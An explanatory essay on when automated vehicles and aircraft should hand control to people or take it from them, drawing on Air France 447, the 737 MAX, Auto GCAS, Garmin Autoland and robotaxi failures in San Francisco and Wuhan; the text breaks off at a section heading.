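After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If it is about to hit something, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

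When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must warn the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop beforehand if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs about 160 metres more to stop at the normal braking limit, so it has to give the warning more than half a kilometre ahead.

Most drivers in the experiments first reacted in less than ten seconds, and the studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended allowing 5 to 15 seconds. Ten seconds won't be enough to wake every sleeping driver, however. The car's ability to reach a safe fallback state alone is a more important protection, although a car stopped in a motorway lane is only relatively safe. A remote helper who serves many vehicles may also receive several calls at once. The ten-second rule also leaves open whether a driver who responds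 badly just after the ten seconds end deserves the blame.

### What drivers say about it

Drivers of cars with less capable automation may get much less warning. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US owners of Level 2 and 3 cars, twelve of whom drove Teslas. Some found it predictable when the car handed back control because they had learned the causes, such as poor visibility. Others found it frightening. One driver complained that the car "dumps me out of autopilot whenever things get slightly confusing". Another said the car handed back control before a sharp bend on a country road because it could not see around the corner. A driver who had relied on the car until then might not have noticed the bend.

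Some takeovers were accidental. Drivers tapped the brake from habit, which switched the automation off. One driver had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show that he was present, but gripping it too firmly gave him control he didn't want. Requiring drivers to confirm a takeover would prevent this, but it would also delay a driver who needed to brake or steer at once. It may be safer to accept some unwanted takeovers and make sure the driver notices them.

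The same driver found constant readiness exhausting. With only 16 volunteers, 13 of them men, the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. They suggest, however, that a driver can be alert and still unprepared, because when the car returns control without explanation, the driver has to guess what it failed to interpret.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

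According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, one of the two co-pilots took the controls almost at once and said so. By the usual measure in driving experiments, this was an excellent takeover. But the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never recognised the stall, even though valid speed readings returned within about a minute of the first failure. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

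The cockpit did not clearly show the pilots that the computers had found conflicting speeds. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it. Lowering the nose could start the warning again, which made the right response seem wrong. The co-pilots had also had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

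The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the pilots had to use rarely used skills, with poor information, in a situation harder than normal flight. It is less clear that passive monitoring was to blame. The autopilot disconnected because it was getting bad information, and a pilot who had been flying by hand would have lost the same speed readings. That pilot might have had a better feel for the aircraft, but would still have needed to know what to do.

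### Preparing people to take over

One remedy is to give people regular periods of manual work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants do two flight tasks by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. At first, participants detected few of these failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had relied on it throughout.

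This shows that a short return to manual work can help people notice a failure, but not that they will handle it well. The National Academies cite separate work in which alternating between manual and automated control helped people retain their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that would be impractical. The warehouse commander could steer the robot for the first few minutes of a search, both to refresh their skill and to learn the route from the entrance. During a rescue, though, this practice may delay help that the missing worker urgently needs.

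Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

A handover summary could restore some of the awareness a person loses on standby. When the robot requests help, it could show the commander: "Stopped. Rangefinder blocked. Door two metres behind. Two rooms unsearched." This is more useful than an alarm because it explains what just happened and what the robot can still do. But the commander has to read and believe it, and the robot can only include what it has detected. A robot with a corrupted map might report the wrong room without indicating any uncertainty.

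In a car, there may be time to tell the driver only one fact, such as the direction of the hazard. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover requests that indicated the hazard's location did not shorten average takeover times, but they note that such requests might still improve the quality of the takeover. A designer who measured only takeover time could therefore discard useful information.

Staged transfer gives the person time to understand the situation before they have full responsibility. The machine might signal that it will soon need help, then wait until the person is watching before handing over the task. It can also make the task easier first. A car travelling at 120 km/h reaches an obstacle 233 metres away in seven seconds, but at 80 km/h it would take ten and a half. Slowing down while it alerts the driver would gain part of those extra three and a half seconds.

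The machine might also hand over only part of the task. The robot could let the commander choose its direction while it continued to control its speed and stop for obstacles. This would reduce the commander's initial workload but risk mode errors. Handing over in stages is most promising when the machine can recognise its limits early. It wouldn't have helped much when the autopilot on Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings.

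People can also practise responding to failures. Drivers in the meta-analysis took over about a second faster the second time, a larger gain than most changes to the warning produced. The practice usually came shortly before the test, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain a year later. Zhang and colleagues still recommend putting effort into preparing and training drivers instead of designing more elaborate takeover requests. They would also prohibit handheld activities where a takeover could be urgent.

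Training must go beyond memorised responses. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies and having them practise on problems the trainer hasn't told them about. The commander might rehearse stopping the robot, finding out which sensors still agree and choosing a safe direction, without knowing which part the trainer has disabled. This training matters most where automation is very dependable, because operators there rarely experience failure in their daily work.

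Even with these remedies, a person needs time to understand a problem before responding. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what has happened and shut it down by hand. A process that can fail disastrously within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one.

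## When should the machine take over from the person?

People readily accept an automatic response from a machine that already runs the process, but are less willing to accept a machine taking control from a person without the person's consent. Under the principle of human-centred automation, people should always keep final authority over machines. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether they should depends on the situation. A person may miss a danger, misjudge it, or understand it but have no time to act. Someone with sole authority may also be blamed for an accident that nobody could have prevented in time.

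Asking for help also takes attention that an overloaded person may not have. Inagaki cites experiments with mixed results. In one, participants who grew tired while doing several tasks became less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. Another suggested that leaving the choice to people could help less when their workload changed suddenly. But in a third, participants managed resources more efficiently if they chose when the automation started. The case for letting the machine take over is therefore strongest in sudden emergencies.

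Sometimes a small intervention would be enough. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. This would have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do.

### An engine failure on the runway

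Inagaki's main example is a rejected take-off. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The crew has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. OGHFA's *Rejected Takeoff*, part of a human factors guide for aircraft operators, describes an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs that overran the runway. In some, the crew was unsure whether the aircraft could fly.

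Inagaki compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. His model allows for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and losses that depend on when a wrong or late decision occurs.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these combine. Let *q* be the probability that the engine really has failed and *h* the probability that the pilot hesitates. Hesitating over a real failure causes a loss of *D*, and stopping for a false alert causes a loss of *c*. Suppose the computer always stops the aircraft if an alert sounds below V1, while a pilot who doesn't hesitate always decides correctly. A pilot who hesitates over a false alert simply carries on, which does no harm. The computer should then decide when

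*qhD > (1 − q)c*.

Suppose *q* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.1. Far below V1, plenty of runway remains, so a short delay does little harm. With *D* = 2 and *c* = 10, the pilot's expected loss is 0.18 and the computer's is 1, so the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a delay could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, and an unnecessary stop is also more dangerous. With *D* = 100 and *c* = 50, the pilot's expected loss is 9 and the computer's is 5, so the computer should decide.

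Inagaki's own model gives the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) say more generally that automation should control a task when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

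Different assumptions can reverse the result. In the simplified example just below V1, if the alert were right only 80% of the time, the pilot's expected loss would be 8 and the computer's 10, so the pilot should decide. The pilot should also decide if the alert were right 90% of the time but the pilot hesitated only 5% of the time. The computer must also have the correct speed and V1 and be able to stop the aircraft reliably. Designers may struggle to estimate *q* and *h* for an event that most pilots rarely experience.

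Better displays are an alternative to taking authority away from the person. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, and the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki, people with this display still decided less accurately than a team in which authority moved between the person and the computer.

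### Warn the driver or brake for them?

Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to a driver who fails to react when the car ahead brakes hard. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents a crash only if three things happen:

1. The computer recognises that the situation is unsafe.
2. It recognises that the driver isn't braking.
3. The driver responds to the warning in time.

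They assume that errors in the first two steps are independent, so the probabilities can be multiplied. If the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, the warning prevents about 65% of the crashes. Automatic braking doesn't need the third step, so it prevents about 93%, assuming the brakes work. With the same sensors, braking always prevents at least as many crashes as a warning.

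Both methods produce the same number of false alarms, but an unnecessary warning is usually just annoying, whereas unnecessary braking could cause a rear-end crash. The equations also don't include how often safe situations occur. Suppose the computer judges 10,000 safe situations for every real emergency. If it mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an emergency, the car brakes unnecessarily about ten times for each real emergency, so most of its automatic braking is unnecessary even though the computer judges 99.9% of safe situations correctly. If it mistakes one in 100,000, the car brakes unnecessarily about once for every ten real emergencies.

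Waiting for more information can reduce false alarms. A warning has to come early enough for the driver to react, but automatic braking can start later and so rely on better evidence. This is a good reason to let a machine act without consent.

The computer might also have to stop a driver from doing something, such as moving into the path of a faster car. It could ignore the steering input, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection, or make the steering wheel stiffer, which they call soft protection. A driver can overcome soft protection by pushing harder, so it is less effective when the computer is right but less harmful when the computer is wrong.

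In simulator experiments where the computer never made a mistake, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people are happier for a machine to do what they failed to do than to stop them from doing what they want to do.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control to prevent this. Janes, a defence publisher, and Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describe roughly this procedure:

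1. The software compares the aircraft's position and path with a map of the terrain.
2. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
4. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a ground collision avoidance system that intervened early would get in their way, and they might switch it off. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. An introduction by the FAA VAIL Project ranks "Do No Harm" above every other requirement. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that, among other things, the recovery maneuver must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's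 structure or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

The test team at first let pilots override the system at any time. According to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, tests showed that even a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then locked pilots out of roll (tilting the wings) and yaw (turning the nose sideways), which makes it harder to spoil a recovery by accident. Pilots can still pull up harder, within limits, and can deactivate the system with a paddle switch on the control stick.

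The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that it saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The counts probably differ because they cover different periods and aircraft.

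In two cases reported by Popular Science, pilots lost consciousness over a Nevada training range. The software activated about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the rescue of a trainee who also lost consciousness in an F-16. These cases are strong evidence that a machine can safely take control without consent, but they don't show how often the software takes control unnecessarily.

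### Emergency autoland in small aircraft

Ground collision avoidance controls an aircraft for a few seconds, but Emergency Autoland can fly the rest of the journey. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed it for small aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two ways it can start by itself. It can start after detecting erratic flying and steadying the aircraft, or after another Garmin system has begun an emergency descent because of low cabin pressure. In both cases, it checks whether the pilot responds and takes over if there is no input.

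The emergency autoland system chooses a runway, broadcasts a distress call, lands and stops the aircraft. But it cannot detect other traffic, does not check official notices of closed runways and does not follow air traffic control instructions to change its route. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, it also cannot abandon a landing and try again. *Emergency Autoland*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, advises organisations to plan how controllers would handle an aircraft under the system's control.

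Those limits would be hard to justify on an airliner with a healthy crew. Garmin's aviation chief, Phil Straub, told The Air Current that a flight without a pilot already has a very low chance of ending well. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require of automatic landing systems on airliners, and this made the equipment affordable for small aircraft.

The first recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency didn't fit that reasoning. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland took over and landed the aircraft near Denver. The FAA confirmed that an emergency autoland system had activated, in a statement quoted by ABC News in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Garmin called it the first start-to-finish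 use in an actual emergency.

Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told FlightGlobal that they had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and didn't know why cabin pressure had fallen. In its statement, the operator didn't explain why the check for a response failed to detect two conscious pilots. They might have been busy with their masks or chosen not to respond, and a system that only checks for input can't distinguish either case from incapacity.

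King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes that the pilots could have switched Autoland off, and the operator reported that they were ready to. But they couldn't take back the radio while Autoland kept flying. In a recording reported by The Air Current, one of them explains that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The operator listed this all-or-nothing design among the reasons for leaving the system on. Conscious pilots would benefit from being able to take back individual tasks, although the same controls could confuse a frightened passenger.

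The landing shows that the system can handle a real fault in bad weather, but it was a single success and the pilots could have intervened. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 15 aircraft models now offer the system. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one real-world activation as of October 2026.

### Cars that stop when the driver doesn't respond

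The UN rules for automated lane keeping let a car stop itself if the driver ignores a request to take over. Some cars can also stop themselves when a driver who should be driving or watching the road becomes unresponsive. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, allows a "risk mitigation function" that steers the car to a safe stop once the car has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive.

A car can easily check whether the driver is responding by sounding a warning and waiting for them to steer, brake or press a button. The check takes time, so it works better when a driver has fainted on a clear motorway than when the car is about to hit a lorry. If the car starts to stop by mistake, a driver who is awake can usually cancel the stop by driving normally, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is still a hazard.

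Another person can sometimes recognise the problem sooner. In 2018 the Japanese manufacturer Hino introduced a coach with emergency stop buttons for the driver and passengers. After a passenger presses a button, the coach waits about three seconds before braking, so a healthy driver can cancel a mistaken or malicious request.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

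On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other. The captain repeatedly raised the nose with electric switches on the control column, but each time MCAS, an automated flight control system, pushed it down again five seconds later. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively, and all 189 people on board died.

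The crew of Flight 610 could have stopped MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnected the tail's electric motor. A different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had done this on the same aircraft the previous day. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pulling back on the control column had stopped such tail movements on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off a false stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crew had to find the single cause of several alarms without knowing that the software existed.

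After that accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, MCAS responded to another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the manual backup wheel. Shortly before impact, the electric motor was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

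Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the tail within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In terms of Inagaki's model, Boeing assumed that *h* was very small. It also underestimated how often the sensor would mislead the software and how much harm a slow response could cause.

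The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 after a redesign. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each real rise in the angle of attack, and it can move the tail only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

Inagaki describes an earlier conflict between a pilot and automation, the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan. A pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and then tried to descend. The autopilot countered the pilot's push as it would a disturbance, by pulling up harder. But it was carrying out a pilot's accidental command, whereas MCAS started by itself on false data.

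### What separates these cases

The systems differ in how they detect trouble, when they act, how much they do and how people can stop them.

| System | Evidence | Timing | Action | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted path and a terrain map | Just before recovery becomes impossible | One pull-up | A paddle switch |
| Emergency Autoland | Signs of trouble and no response, or a button | After a check, or at once if someone presses the button | Flies and lands | The pilot switches it off |
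| Car that stops for an unresponsive driver | No response to warnings | After the warnings | Slows and stops | The driver resumes driving |
| Original MCAS | One angle sensor | As soon as the angle seemed too steep | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Two cutout switches |
| Redesigned MCAS | Two sensors that must agree | As soon as the angle seems too steep | One limited push | The column counters it; the cutout switches stop it |

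An override gives little protection if people don't recognise when to use it. Auto GCAS restricts what pilots can do during a recovery more than MCAS did, yet it is much safer, partly because the pilots know about it and it soon returns control to them. *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, by the pilots' organisation ALPA Japan, reasonably calls for the aircraft to clearly indicate any automatic change affecting its path and let pilots undo it immediately.

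When the machine should take over also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually moves the aircraft away from the ground, while a needless push by MCAS moved it towards the ground. The machine can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would be nearly harmless. If a mistake could destroy the aircraft, the machine needs independent sensors and a limit on its action that holds even if the crew never works out what is happening.

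Waiting until the last moment to take over reduces false alarms. Auto GCAS can wait that long because one short manoeuvre can still prevent the crash. But Autoland needs time to reach a runway, so it has to start earlier, which increases the risk of taking over from pilots who are able to fly.

### Could automation replace the second pilot?

Airliners normally fly with two pilots at the controls, who check each other's work and can take over from each other. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. EASA commissioned a study, led by NLR, of this arrangement and of flights with only one pilot on board.

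The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as having two pilots. It identified several problems: detecting that the lone pilot had become incapacitated, tiredness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. Automation could do much of the flying, but it couldn't yet replace the second pilot as a check on the first. It may also help least when the crew most needs help. According to an FAA safety framework, automation can add to pilots' workload in demanding situations, including when something fails.

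Emergency Autoland is consistent with this conclusion because it only has to be better than having nobody able to fly the aircraft. A substitute for the second pilot would have to match a trained person who is already in the cockpit, and do so on every flight rather than only in a rare emergency. After the study, EASA turned from rules for flying with one pilot at the controls to whether more advanced "smart cockpits" could make flying with two pilots safer.

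## What happens when many systems need help at once?

A co-pilot or the driver of a partly automated car backs up a single vehicle. Companies that run driverless taxis would save little if they paid someone to watch each car, so a small remote team helps the whole fleet. This works as long as only a few cars need help at a time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had robotaxis throughout the affected area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car first asks a remote helper to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, an account the company published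 three days after the fire.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave roughly this timeline:

- At noon, the first signals failed. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and the helpers fell behind.
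- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or recall them faster.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone had to fetch it. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because some cars stopped for ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

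Waymo has not publicly disclosed how long the cars waited. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo at first told regulators that even the number of stalled cars was a trade secret. The later filing gave the number of stops but not how long they lasted, and company representatives declined to give city supervisors the wait times in March 2026.

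According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Firefighters and other emergency workers had to move at least two cars themselves. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's explanation, that its helpers could not keep up with requests, supports his diagnosis.

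Waymo replied that the scale of the power cut had created unusual conditions. In its filing, it argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully and that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules. It was more apologetic at the city's hearing in March, where a manager accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

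Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without sending a request. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency.

### How many machines can one person serve?

What happens depends on how often the systems need help and how long each request takes. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) supposes that automated cars do all the driving in the United States and that each needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 records in California. An operator who never paused could then serve 397 × 60 / 5 = 4,764 moving cars. Because operators work in shifts and requests arrive unevenly, Goodall estimates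 that 19,072 operators would be needed for the roughly 12 million cars on the road at any moment, or about one for every 600 cars.

To allow for uneven arrivals, Goodall uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. If *N* helpers are on duty and the work would keep *A* of them busy on average, the probability that a new request has to wait is

*P = W/(S + W)*,

where *W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)* and *S* is the sum of *Aⁱ/i!* for *i* from 0 to *N* − 1.

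For example, suppose ten helpers take an average of 30 seconds per request, so they can clear 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, *A* is 5 and a new request has only a 4% chance of waiting. At 18 a minute, *A* is 9 and the chance is 67%. Cutting staff until everyone is busy saves money but makes most requests wait. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) describes the same trade-off for remotely driven trucks.

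The formula assumes that each car needs help independently of the others. That is reasonable for flat tyres and badly parked lorries, but not for a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update, each of which can affect the whole fleet. Likewise, if a fire brigade sent ten identical robots into the warehouse, the same soot could blind all ten.

In a hypothetical power cut, the ten helpers receive 30 requests a minute. They can still clear only 20, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the helpers need another half hour to clear the queue.

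On a real road, it could be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other. He also suspects that companies in this industry are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could add to the delay.

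Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not continuously watch the cars. If staffing was similar in December, each helper would have had about 12 of San Francisco's 829 cars, even with no other city to serve. At 30 seconds per answer, the twelfth car in line would have waited about six minutes and might have needed help again at the next dark traffic light.

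It is hard for outsiders to judge whether 70 helpers are enough on a normal day. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven companies, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help.

More remote operators wouldn't solve the problem if the event that made many cars need help also cut the operators' link to them. Goodall considers this in a study of how governments might immobilise automated cars, for instance by jamming their wireless signals. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If all of them needed a remote driver at once, the 19,072 operators for the entire country would be far too few, and jamming could stop even those from helping.

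### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police received the first calls at 8:57 pm. At least 100 of the company's more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city stopped. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

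*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters story in The Standard, cites local reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure".

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. It also reports that other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars and that the emergency buttons failed to bring effective help. A lost connection is a plausible cause, and a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said an operator had blamed the network. But Baidu had not published the cause by early September, so this explanation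 remains unconfirmed.

San Francisco had too few helpers for the requests, while in Wuhan, if ifeng is right, even more helpers might not have been able to reach the cars. In both cities, the cars' fallback was to stop and wait. One car stopped on a quiet street is usually only a nuisance, but 100 cars stopped on busy roads endanger their passengers and other drivers. Engineers therefore have to judge whether a fallback state is safe by what happens when the whole fleet enters it. Smith has long argued for a minimum standard for such states, and thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as fully self-driving.

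The Chinese government suspended new robotaxi permits a few weeks after the stoppage (Gioino, 2026) and authorised robotaxis again in July. FintecDaily reports that Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. A proposed national safety standard would require automated cars to find a reasonable course of action on their own when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

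### Reducing the queue

The ten-helper example shows what different remedies can do when 30 requests arrive each minute.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Without a link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider authority for the cars | If half the requests become unnecessary, 15 a minute remain and the queue shrinks | Works if the cars can recognise the emergency themselves | Nobody checks a doubtful crossing |
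| One instruction to the whole fleet | One decision replaces many separate answers | Fails | A mistake reaches every car |
| Priority rules | Urgent requests go first, but the queue still grows | Fails | Other cars wait longer |
| Reserve staff | Five more helpers stop the growth but don't clear the queue | Fails | Idle staff cost money, and others may arrive too late |
| Early suspension | New trips stop adding requests | Works only if the cars can park by themselves | People lose transport when they may need it |
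| Local technicians | They remove cars that cannot move | Works once they know where the cars are | They have to get through the same traffic |

Priority rules can help a great deal even though they don't increase capacity. Suppose three of the 30 requests each minute come from cars blocking emergency routes. The helpers can answer those three almost at once and still have time for 17 others. The queue still grows by 10 a minute, but a car blocking an ambulance doesn't have to wait behind 300 others. The system has to identify which cars are in the way, and Smith points out that it may have to free them in a certain order because one robotaxi can trap another.

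Letting the cars decide more on their own is the most promising remedy for a problem like San Francisco's, because they could already cross dark signals and many of their requests were only for confirmation. Waymo's new blackout setting does this in a declared emergency, but it removes a human check when traffic is most disorderly. That check was already imperfect. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave it wrong information.

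If a person has to declare the emergency, the declaration also has to reach the cars. A rule stored on board, such as treating several dark signals in a row as a power cut, would still work if the cars lost their connection. The rule would have to be conservative, since a dirty camera might also make several working signals look dark.

Suspending the service early limits the queue. In the example, stopping new requests after 10 minutes leaves 100 cars waiting, which the helpers clear in 5 minutes. Stopping them after 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service after requests surged, would leave 550 cars, which would take almost half an hour to clear. In practice, suspended cars still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot, so a company may have to park many of them nearby first. Waymo did this and returned the parked cars to its depots in waves.

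Another approach is for the car to request help before it needs it. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analyse a system in which a car approaching a difficult place sends its position in advance. Software simulates what might happen next, and several helpers each choose what the car should do in one of the simulated situations, so the car has an answer ready when it arrives. This could avoid a stop on an ordinary day, but it could worsen the overload in a city-wide emergency because each request creates a batch of tasks instead of one.

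### Sending each failure to the right person

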